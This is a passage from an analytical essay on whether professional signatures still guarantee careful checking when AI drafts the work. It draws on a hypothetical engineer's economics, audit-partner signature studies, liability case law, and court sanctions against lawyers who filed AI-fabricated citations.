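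A shortage of hours is a bigger problem. N cancels only if the signer would sign the same number of reports with or without proper checks, and the hypothetical engineer would not. With 1,000 hours a year, the engineer can spend an hour on each of 1,000 reports and earn a margin of $20,000. If the engineer cuts each check to three minutes, which costs $5, and readers keep paying $120, the engineer can sign 20,000 reports and earn $115 on each, or $2.3 million in a year. The future profit at risk is worth only $400,000, so even certain discovery wouldn't deter the engineer from switching to shorter checks.

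A higher fee could solve this only if the chance of discovery were above 95 per cent, because a higher fee also makes the 19,000 extra reports more profitable. Even if discovery were certain, the fee would have to be at least $2,000 for a check that costs $100. Klein and Leffler anticipated the problem. At 5 per cent interest, their argument requires that cheating increase a seller's output by no more than twenty times its honest level. They thought this condition quite reasonable, and it was when a junior engineer needed a week to draft a report. The invented engineer's output rises by nineteen times its honest level, which is close to the limit even if discovery is certain.

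Readers could guard against this if the number of reports each engineer signs were public. An engineer who signs 20,000 reports in a year can't have spent an hour on each, so readers could spot the problem before any roof failed.

Readers who blame the AI also weaken the bond, because the engineer loses business only if readers discover the skipped checks and hold the engineer responsible for them. If half the readers accept the poor excuse that "the machine said so," the engineer loses only half as much business, and the chance of discovery has to be twice as high to make checking worthwhile.

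Delay matters too, because the engineer keeps earning until the failure is discovered. If that takes ten years, the required chance of discovery rises from 25 to 39 per cent. If it takes thirty years, as it might with a beam too weak for heavy snow, the engineer does better by skipping the check even if discovery is certain.

| Case, with the same number of reports signed either way | Chance of discovery needed for checking to pay |
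|---|---|
| $20 margin, failures known within a year | 25% |
| $10 margin | 50% |
| $4 margin | Even certainty is not enough |
| $20 margin, half the readers blame the AI | 50% |
| $20 margin, failures known after ten years | 39% |
| $20 margin, failures known after thirty years | Even certainty is not enough |

### Judging failure rates

An hour's check still leaves 5 bad reports in every 1,000, although the calculation so far has treated a failure as proof that the signer skipped the check. The firm of twenty careful engineers passes on 100 bad reports a year, and has roughly a 10 per cent chance each year that at least one comes to light. If readers abandon a firm after a single failure, this one will lose its business after about ten years on average, however carefully it works. Because it then has less future profit to protect, it would save $100 a report by skipping a year's checks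 and could expect to lose only about $74 in future profit. The rule is meant to punish carelessness, but on these figures it would give the firm a reason to skip the checks.

Readers would do better to judge signers by their failure rates. Over ten years, they would typically hear of about one failure from the careful firm and about ten from a firm of the same size that never checked. They would also need to know how many reports each firm had signed. An engineer who signs 1,000 reports without reading them passes 50 bad ones, which is half as many as the careful firm passes, but the engineer's error rate is ten times as high. News reports of collapsed roofs don't include the number that stayed up, so somebody has to record both the signatures and the failures.

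### Gatekeepers and Arthur Andersen

Investors have little chance of checking a company's accounts themselves. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a theory of gatekeepers, outsiders who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and a lawyer can refuse to write an opinion that a deal depends on. John Coffee, another legal scholar, describes gatekeepers as pledging their own reputations for their clients. A company's managers might make a fortune from one set of false accounts, whereas the auditor earns only a fee from that company and has many other clients to lose. Investors therefore have some reason to believe the auditor even if they distrust the managers.

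Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts is hard to explain with this theory. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and Enron was an energy company that concealed debts and losses before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. According to the theory, a firm that weighed this fee against its whole business should have refused to sign.

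Arthur Andersen collapsed after its staff destroyed Enron documents. Many clients left, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Liability makes it hard to say how much of this was due to reputation. Clients had a practical reason to leave a firm that might lose the right to audit them, whatever they thought of its work. The accounting researchers Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after the firm admitted in January 2002 to shredding documents. Prosecutors charged the firm two months later. The fall looks like a loss of reputation, although later researchers attributed it to other market news at the time.

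The threat to Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving Enron's accounts. Coffee argues that during the 1990s auditors became less likely to face successful lawsuits, while consulting work gave them more reason to please their clients. The firm's interests also differed from those of the people who worked for it. Losing Enron would have been a personal disaster for the partner in charge of its audit, while all the partners shared the risk to Andersen's name. When an in-house specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

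Other firms have tolerated weak partners for similar reasons. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American audits from a period when the public did not know which partner led each one. When a company had to restate its accounts to correct errors, its audit firm often moved the partner off that client and others. Firms with ineffective quality control tended to keep low-quality partners, especially those who could bring in large fees.

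A valuable firm name may not be enough if the person who decides whether to sign has little personal reputation at stake. One remedy, tried in several countries, is to make that person's name public.

### When audit partners had to sign

Many audit partners used to sign only in the firm's name. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, UK law has required the engagement partner, who leads the audit, to sign the report personally. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared UK companies before and after the change, and also compared them with matched companies in the United States and other European countries.

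Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers use indirect measures. One is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's accounting adjustments that a statistical model can't explain. Large ones may mean that managers have manipulated the profits. In the first year of personal signatures, Carcello and Li found lower abnormal accruals. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and meeting one can also be a sign of manipulation. Auditors qualified their reports more often, expressing reservations about the accounts. Average fees rose slightly, from $475,900 to $477,000.

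These results fit the bond account, but other changes could explain them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, points out that the UK introduced several other audit and reporting requirements at about the same time. The study also covers the financial crisis, when many companies' accounts were changing for reasons unrelated to signatures.

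The Netherlands, which had no tradition of personal signatures, introduced them at a different time. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, using the UK, which had not yet introduced its own rule, as a comparison. They found no substantial change on any of several measures, and their statistical tests suggested that they would have detected an effect large enough to matter. They speculated that this was because Dutch auditors were already highly accountable.

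*The facade of accountability* (2025) finds the opposite of Carcello and Li's result. It compares UK companies with those in four European markets that had introduced personal signatures earlier. After the UK rule took effect, abnormal accruals rose in the UK relative to those markets. So did real earnings management, in which managers change business decisions, such as when to spend money, to make profits look better. The study calls the signature a symbolic gesture, especially in sectors where auditors are unlikely to be sued.

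The two UK studies used different comparison groups, and the financial crisis affected some countries more than others, so the choice of group may have determined their results. Together with the Dutch result, they give little reason to be confident that personal signatures improved audits.

### Names without signatures in the United States

The PCAOB proposed personal signatures in 2009, and accounting firms objected for years. They argued that a partner named in the audit report might face new legal claims and would add unnecessary procedures for self-protection. As a compromise, the board's final rule has required audit firms since 31 January 2017 to name the engagement partner on a separate form, which the board publishes in a searchable database. The partner still signs the report only in the firm's name.

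The board expected this to create "an additional reputation risk" for partners. It chose the separate form largely to avoid adding liability, so the American rule comes closer than the UK one to a test of reputation alone.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, examined the first year of the rule. (Li also worked on the UK study.) Their samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. In a simple comparison with the previous year, abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts both fell, which seemed encouraging. But auditors seemed more likely to issue a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls, and fees rose.

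The researchers then looked for the same changes in two control groups that the rule had not affected. One was large companies that had already identified their audit partners in shareholder meeting materials. The other was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. If publishing names had improved audits, quality should have risen more among the companies whose partners were newly identified. The difference was not statistically significant on eight of nine measures. The exception was how promptly companies recorded bad news in their profits compared with good news. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to the companies that had already identified their partners, but not relative to the other control group.

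A result like this may simply mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated the range of effects consistent with their data. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the range ran from a fall in abnormal accruals of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in the UK, which is outside that range, so an effect of that size is unlikely in the United States.

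Other researchers were more positive. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of the rule. But Cunningham and colleagues note that this study compared companies only with their own previous year, so it couldn't separate the rule's effects from existing trends. Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, associated the rule with lower abnormal accruals and a higher chance of auditors detecting weak internal controls. They also cite an earlier study in which partners made more aggressive judgements about writing down assets after being required to disclose their names or sign.

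CPA Practice Advisor's *Does Audit Partner Discloure Rule Enhance Financial Reporting?* (2019) quotes two explanations from Cunningham and colleagues for the weak effect. Partners may already have felt accountable enough, or a name on a separate form may not make them feel more accountable.

Liability makes it hard to choose between these explanations, or to compare the countries. Auditors face more lawsuits in the United States than in the UK, which has no class actions, so US auditors may already have had a strong motive to check their work before their names became public. The UK rule also put the partner's signature on the report, which may have increased the partner's fear of being sued as well as the risk to their reputation. An investor at the pension fund CalPERS, quoted in the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Rules to Require Disclosure of Engagement Partner*, argued that "a signature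 alone would not increase liability", because liability arises from a bad audit. But partners who believed otherwise might have worked more carefully for fear of being sued, and the improvement would look like an effect of reputation.

### What investors do with the names

A reputational bond works only if the people who rely on signatures pay attention to who signed. In *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in trading volume, share returns and the gap between buying and selling prices after American firms disclosed the names of their audit partners. They found little reaction in the first three years, even when a partner had a history of restatements.

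CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) describes a study by Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson of market reactions to restatements. When one of an audit partner's clients announced one, shares in the partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less than those of other companies affected by the news. The effect was larger for severe restatements and more noticeable among smaller, riskier and less profitable clients.

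A failure in one audit reduced investors' confidence in other audits led by the same partner, which is the best evidence that a named signature carries a reputation. However, the immediate loss fell on the clients' shareholders, and partners suffer only if clients or firms replace them.

Investors have reason to react this way if past failures predict future ones. The PCAOB describes a study from Taiwan in which partners with a client that had recently restated its accounts were more likely to have other clients that were misstating theirs. The association was weaker for experienced partners. The PCAOB also cites Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni, who found that individual audit partners in Sweden tended to repeat similar reporting failures. But the accounting scholar William Kinney objected that if firms give their best partners the riskiest audits, a poor record may belong to a good auditor.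 Engineers' failure rates would also need adjusting for risk, since an engineer who specialises in old timber roofs will probably see more of them fail than one who signs only new roofs.

The American database makes such counting possible because it lists the audits each partner has led. Anyone can combine that list with restatement records to calculate a partner's restatement rate. Each partner has an identification number. When a partner changes firms, the firm must link the new number to the old one, which makes it harder to leave a bad record behind. A similar register for engineers would have to include every report they seal, because a list of failures alone would make careful engineers who sign many reports look bad.

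Public records can also give signers a reason to hide mistakes, because signers can protect their reputations either by checking carefully or by keeping quiet about errors. The trade publication CFO describes an experiment suggesting that investors react more strongly to bad news about an individual than about a group. The researchers worried that named partners would be less willing to press managers to correct past accounts, because a correction would damage the partners' own records. An engineer who finds an error in a report they have already sealed has the same temptation.

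### Whether the act of signing makes people more careful

In its 2009 proposal, the PCAOB suggested that signing itself affects people psychologically, apart from any publicity. Blay, Gooden and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, tried to separate the effect of signing from that of disclosure in an experimental audit market. Participants misreported less when the rules required disclosure of the auditor's identity than when they required neither disclosure nor a signature. They misreported even less when the rules required both.

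The experiment avoids the confounding effect of other laws changing at the same time, but participants in its artificial market had no careers or licences at stake. The effects came from people who were more sensitive to social norms. If the signature had worked purely as a financial bond, it should also have influenced people who cared only about money. It seems to have reminded some participants how they ought to behave.

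A better-known study of this idea turned out to rely partly on fabricated data. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before giving any information rather than at the end. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and a field study in which car insurance customers seemed to declare about 10 per cent more miles driven when they signed first. Government agencies adopted the practice of signing first.

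In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six replications, and signing first made no difference to honesty in any of them. Five tested the idea in new ways, with 4,559 participants in total, and the sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. The following year, the statistics blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

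The replications tested where people sign, so they don't rule out that having to sign at all makes people more careful. But moving the signature box to the top of a report is unlikely to make an engineer check it better. Even if signing prompts some people to think about their duty, it may not do so for someone who signs 80 times a day.

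## Signing as accepting liability

A court can enforce the duty that comes with a seal even against an engineer who seals 80 reports a day and never thinks about that duty. The value of this liability to a reader depends on whether the reader can sue, how much the engineer can pay and how often anyone discovers a bad report.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a signature on a court paper means. At least one lawyer must sign every written motion, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. *AI & Sanctions* (Hoeflich, 2026) reprints the current text. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The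 lawyer certifies a belief formed after that inquiry, so a lawyer who inquires properly and turns out to be wrong has not broken the rule.

An earlier version of Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force from 1983, treated a signature on a court paper as certifying that the signer had read it. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991). Business Guides planted false entries in its trade directories to catch copiers. It accused a one-man company of copying ten of these entries and asked a court for an urgent order. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained nothing false. Business Guides had signed its papers without making those calls, and had to pay $13,865.66.

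When the Supreme Court upheld the penalty, it wrote that signing "denotes merit". It suggested that a judge who had heard only one side might reasonably give the accusations a little more weight because the accuser risked a penalty if they were baseless. The risk of liability would then be some evidence for the accusations, although in this case that inference would have misled the judge.

The court also said the rule's main aim was to deter baseless filings, not to reward their victims. The small company had asked for damages for the wider harm it had suffered, but the trial judge awarded only its legal expenses. A penalty can therefore discourage careless signing without fully compensating the injured party. An insurer's guarantee on a building, by contrast, pays for the damage but may give the engineer no reason to check.

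### Which readers can sue

Clients can usually sue an engineer under their contract. Other readers have no contract with the engineer, so they must normally rely on negligence law, which limits who can recover money lost by trusting a careless statement.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case, auditors certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing the importer would show them to lenders but not which lenders. One lender relied on a copy and lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected its negligence claim because allowing it would expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

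Cardozo let the lender pursue a claim for fraud. A jury could find fraud if the auditors had claimed to know something they did not. An engineer who certifies that they checked a report they never opened might therefore owe damages to strangers, even where a merely careless engineer would not.

English law took a different approach in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked, through its own bank, whether one of its customers was creditworthy. The customer's bank gave a favourable answer but headed it "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had expressly refused that responsibility.

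This resembles the philosophers' idea that a signer gives the reader their word, but courts look at what the signer said and did and how a reasonable person would have understood it. An engineer who clicks "sign" out of habit can therefore assume responsibility without meaning to. The bank's answer also shows that an expert can offer an honest opinion, which may be good evidence, while declining responsibility for it.

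In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords narrowed the class of readers who can sue. Caparo had bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit where there should have been a loss. The court held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care because they had prepared the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's management, not to help anyone decide whether to invest. A signer generally owes a duty only if they know that the statement will reach a particular reader, or a member of an identifiable group, who is likely to rely on it for a particular purpose.

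House buyers sometimes meet this test. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that the support beneath a chimney had been removed. The chimney later fell through the roof. The buyer had paid for the valuation, and the surveyor knew she would probably rely on it. The House of Lords held him liable to her despite a disclaimer.

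The invented buyer who receives an engineer's report from a homeowner four years after the survey is in a weaker position. The engineer addressed the report to the homeowner and had no particular sale in mind, so an English court following *Caparo* would probably find no duty to the buyer. (Statutes on defective buildings may help later owners in some circumstances, and American states differ in how far they extend liability to third parties.)

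Many American states also bar lawsuits against designers a fixed number of years after construction, often around ten. If a beam fails in heavy snow after thirty years, the engineer may no longer be answerable to anyone for it.

### When accepting liability is informative

The economist Sanford Grossman explained in 1981 how a warranty can inform buyers who can't judge quality themselves. A promise to pay for failures costs less to a seller whose work seldom fails. Sellers of good work therefore have a reason to offer the promise, and buyers can suspect that a seller who refuses expects failures. The inference works only if the warranty would cost the seller more for bad work than for good work.

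To apply this to the invented engineer, suppose that one serious error in ten leads to a $50,000 claim and that the engineer has $1 million. The expected cost of accepting liability for one report is:

residual error × share of errors that lead to a claim × size of the claim

The expected payout is 0.5% × 10% × $50,000, or $25, for the one-hour check and 4.5% × 10% × $50,000, or $225, for the three-minute check. If readers offer an extra $100 for a report whose engineer accepts liability, the careful engineer gains $75 on average by agreeing and the hasty one loses $125. A reader who sees an engineer accept the offer can therefore infer that the checks are careful. Any extra payment between $25 and $225 would support the same inference, as long as both engineers expect to pay every claim in full.

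An ordinary signature gives the reader this information less directly, because the law attaches liability to it whether or not the engineer would have offered a warranty. Engineers in the same town who sign reports accept roughly the same legal duty, so a reader might learn more from the contract, where some engineers cap their liability at their fee and others accept a much higher limit.

Another difference between negligence and a warranty should help the careful engineer. A warranty pays for every failure it covers, but an engineer who made a reasonable check and missed something has a defence to a negligence claim. An engineer who had signed 20,000 reports that year would find it hard to convince a court that the check was reasonable. The expected cost could then fall below $25 for the careful engineer and stay close to $225 for the hasty one. But a court has to find out what each of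 them did, and an innocent engineer may pay to settle a claim that would be expensive to defend.

An engineer can also accept liability as an insurer does, without any belief about the particular report. The engineer might accept $225 in expected claims as a cost of doing business and sign for a fee that covers it. The reader would then have a real promise of payment, but not the engineer's opinion of the roof.

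### More claims than the engineer can pay

The engineer who spends an hour on each report signs 5 bad ones a year, which lead on average to half a claim, or $25,000. The engineer who spends three minutes on each signs 900 bad ones, which lead to 90 claims worth $4.5 million, but has only $1 million to pay them.

| | One-hour check | Three-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports signed in a year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
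| Signed reports with a serious error | 5 | 900 |
| Expected claims | 0.5 | 90 |
| Expected value of claims | $25,000 | $4.5 million |
| Amount claimants can collect | $25,000 | At most $1 million |
| Cost to the engineer per report | $25 | At most $50 |

All 90 claimants held reports with the same seal and had the same right to sue. If they share the $1 million equally, each receives about $11,000 towards a $50,000 loss. If the engineer pays them in the order they sue, the first 20 recover their full losses and the other 70 recover nothing.

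The limit also weakens the signal. The hasty engineer's cost of accepting liability falls from $225 a report to no more than $50, so both engineers would now accept it for an extra payment of $100. Only a payment between $25 and $50 would still attract the careful engineer alone. An engineer with no assets would accept liability for any payment, however small.

Liability also deters less for the same reason, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Expected claims of $225 per report add up to $1 million after about 4,400 reports, so the engineer has little more to lose by signing the remaining 15,600.

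The earlier comparison of fees and reputation left these claims out. Including them turns the careful engineer's profit of $20 a report into a loss of $5, so the fee would have to rise from $120 to $145 to restore the profit. At that fee, the hasty engineer would have $2.8 million left after spending $5 on each check, and paying $4.5 million in claims would turn that into a loss of $1.7 million. Full liability would therefore make mass signing unprofitable, which the threat to reputation did not do. But if the year's fees are gone by the time the roofs fail, claimants can reach only the original $1 million, and the hasty engineer comes out $1.8 million ahead, compared with $20,000 for the careful one.

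Professional insurance can pay claims that the engineer can't, but it leaves the engineer with less to lose unless the insurer charges more to engineers who check hastily.

### Lawyers who signed fabricated citations

Court filings provide the fullest public record of professionals signing AI drafts without checking them, because anyone with a legal database can quickly discover that a cited case doesn't exist. Structural failures, by comparison, can take decades to appear. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

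The High Court in London considered two such cases together in June 2025, in a judgment usually called *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister's arguments for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor filed papers that cited 45 authorities, 18 of them fictitious. He had relied on research his client did with AI, so he was signing for a layman's legal work. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

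American penalties have grown. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the judge struck out the plaintiffs' papers and permanently dismissed their claims. According to *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, published by the legal software company Vaquill AI, orders from December 2025 and March 2026 required two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204.38.

Appeals courts have also begun to penalise lawyers. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) filed briefs with more than two dozen citations that were wrong, misrepresented or invented. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a punitive fine of $15,000 on each lawyer and ordered them together to pay more than $30,000 for their opponents' legal fees, plus double costs, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated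 Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the Seventh Circuit found that roughly half the cases in one brief didn't exist or came from a different court. It fined the lawyer who had signed the brief $5,000.

Some judges have focused on what lawyers do after someone finds an error. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* describes *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which a lawyer repeatedly denied using AI. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit found the denials knowing or reckless. It also held that replacing an invented citation with a real one does not correct the false statement unless the lawyer discloses that the first was invented. The ruling makes it riskier for a signer to conceal a mistake, though only if the concealment comes to light.

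A party awarded a penalty may still struggle to collect it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer gave opponents the "runaround" when they tried to recover their costs, so the judge had to issue a further order for nearly $39,000. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the overwhelming majority came from solo or small firms. Such firms often have fewer assets than large ones, and their lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check a brief.

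The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main international database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total greatly overstates how often professionals signed such material. For Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

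The count for American lawyers alone is smaller but has risen quickly. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) used Charlotin's data to count 14 decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

### Whether the penalties deter careless signing

By mid-2025 some judges had concluded that small fines were not working. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, which Hoeflich quotes, Judge Anna Manasco wrote that a penalty had to be large enough to make this misuse of AI "unprofitable". She also noted that fines and reprimands have little effect when the client learns what happened and keeps the lawyer. An Alabama government agency had done so, which meant that the threat to the lawyer's reputation had failed too.

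*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) similarly found that more than 1,000 filings contained fabricated citations and that the number was still growing despite the penalties. More recent figures show a decline. Robert reports that Charlotin's database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

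The last figure covers only about half a quarter and will probably rise, because cases can take months to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from before 2026, so more than 200 older decisions seem to have been added since. The fall from the first quarter to the third may also shrink.

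Even a lasting fall would not show that penalties work. The database contains judges' decisions, and Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation that someone files. The number of decisions depends on three quantities:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × share of those that a court catches and writes about

If lawyers became more careful and halved the share of filings that contain a fabrication, but the number of AI-assisted filings tripled, the count would rise by half even though the threat of penalties was working. The count would fall if judges grew tired of writing about fake cases or if the errors became harder to notice.

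Courts do miss fabricated citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute between former partners over visits to their dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer failed to notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. No one found the fabrications until the appeal.

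Charlotin attributes the decline in 2026 largely to better AI models and tools, according to Robert. Better tools would reduce errors without making any lawyer more careful. An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about this explanation. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, which produced more than 8,000 citations. The share that was fabricated or mismatched fell from about 25 per cent in early models to 1.23 per cent in the best one from mid-2024, but was 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The experiment ended before the newer models and legal research tools of 2026, so it can't rule out that they caused the decline.

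A fixed fine also deters less as drafting improves, because an unchecked brief becomes less likely to lead to one. Suppose a lawyer would need three hours, worth $900, to check a brief with 27 citations, and the fine for filing a fabricated citation is $10,000. (The Oregon Court of Appeals imposed a fine of that size in 2026 over a brief in which 9 of 27 citations were wrong.) The expected fine exceeds the $900 saved by not checking only if an unchecked brief has more than a 9 per cent chance of being fined.

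| Citations that are fabricated | Chance that a 27-citation brief has at least one | Share of bad briefs courts must catch for the fine to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 84% | 11% |
| 1.23% | 28% | 32% |
| 0.2% (invented) | 5% | Even catching all of them is not enough |

These figures treat the citations as independent and leave out suspension and lost clients. They show why a lawyer with a very good drafting system might stop checking even if courts stayed just as vigilant. To keep the lawyer checking, the fine would have to grow as errors became rarer.

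ComplexDiscovery explains that Oregon's state courts have tried to make a lawyer's exposure easier to calculate by setting an amount for each false citation and each false quotation. Lawyers then pay more for worse work, as Grossman's argument requires, but only if someone notices the errors.

Garner compares the present penalties to speed cameras, which slow drivers down only while they keep catching people. Invented cases are easier to expose than real cases that don't quite support the argument, a mistake lawyers made long before they had AI. Software might help courts catch these subtler errors, but Liu and colleagues found that a checking system built on GPT-5 identified only 52.8 per cent of citations that pointed to the wrong page. Garner thinks nobody yet knows whether lawyers have changed their habits, because no survey tracks how carefully they check. Verifying every citation in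 a random sample of filings each year would be a much better test than counting decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system over which that person had little control. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

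One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little recent practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. She thinks they paid too little attention to a system that had left the crew to do the hardest flying at the worst moment.

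Signing can put a professional in a similar position. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, which Hoeflich describes, one lawyer added material from an AI tool to a motion without telling the colleagues whose names were also on it. A federal judge in Kansas held in 2026 that every signer had a duty to inquire and couldn't delegate it, and fined each of them between $1,000 and $5,000. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer's role was to help an out-of-state colleague comply with the court's rules. The judge ordered the local lawyer to pay 15 per cent of the opponents' fees because the lawyer had failed to take a meaningful part in the case.

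However, these lawyers could have read the papers or refused to sign them. Unlike a pilot whose autopilot disconnects in flight, an engineer who opens an AI draft has not yet accepted responsibility for it and can still decline. Signers are useful as gatekeepers only because they can refuse. If they could escape liability by showing that they did not know what was in the document, that defence would work best for the least careful signers.

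This reply is convincing when the signer has a real choice. The hypothetical engineer decides how many reports to accept and keeps the profit from signing 20,000, so it is fair to hold them responsible even though the software made the original mistakes. They are still responsible even though they couldn't have identified the 900 bad reports in three minutes each, because they knew they had spent only that long.

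An employee with a quota has less choice. Suppose a company pays an engineer to seal 80 reports a day and dismisses anyone who falls behind. The company sets the pace and takes the profit, but the seal carries the engineer's name. Punishing only the engineer would do little to change the pace if the company could hire a replacement. A junior professional may also be too inexperienced to know that refusing is justified. In *Ayinde*, the court took into account that the barrister was very junior and raised questions about who had supervised her.

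Courts can adjust for this. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. In a Chicago case that the UIC Law Library describes, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500. Since 1993, Rule 11 has also generally made a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, which gives the people who set the workload a reason to care about the checks.

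None of these penalties fell on the companies that made the drafting software. A supplier has less reason to prevent errors when the signer is liable for them, although customers may eventually choose a more reliable product. The right to refuse to sign doesn't solve this problem. An engineer who declines to seal a doubtful report avoids liability for it, but if the employer finds someone else to seal it, the family still moves into a house with the same roof.

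## What happens to the signal when signing becomes cheap

An engineer asked to seal a doubtful report must either give up the fee or risk a liability claim. Readers can learn something about the report from that decision only if engineers with bad work tend to decide differently from those with good work. Economists call this kind of act a costly signal, because it informs by costing more for those with something bad to hide. AI can make signing cheap for all engineers at once, whether their work is good or bad.

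### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in 1973, using education as his main example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. But if a degree takes far more effort for less able people, only more able people will find it worth getting, and employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

The signal must therefore cost less than it is worth to people with something good to show, and more than it is worth to everyone else. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, states the condition for applicants of high and low ability. If employers' recognition is worth Δ to an applicant, a signal separates the two groups when

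cost to high-ability applicants < Δ ≤ cost to low-ability applicants

Suppose an engineer has to assemble a file of supporting calculations before sealing a design, and the seal is worth three hours' work to the engineer. The file takes one hour for a sound design and six for an unsound one, which requires inventing figures that agree with one another. An engineer who knows which designs are sound therefore gains two hours by sealing a sound one and loses three by sealing an unsound one. Only sound designs get sealed, so readers can rely on the seal without opening the file.

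Now suppose that AI can produce a convincing file for any design, sound or unsound, in five minutes. The engineer gains almost three hours from every signature, so she signs everything. If 5 per cent of all designs are unsound, then 5 per cent of the sealed designs are unsound too, and the seal gives readers no additional reason to trust a design.

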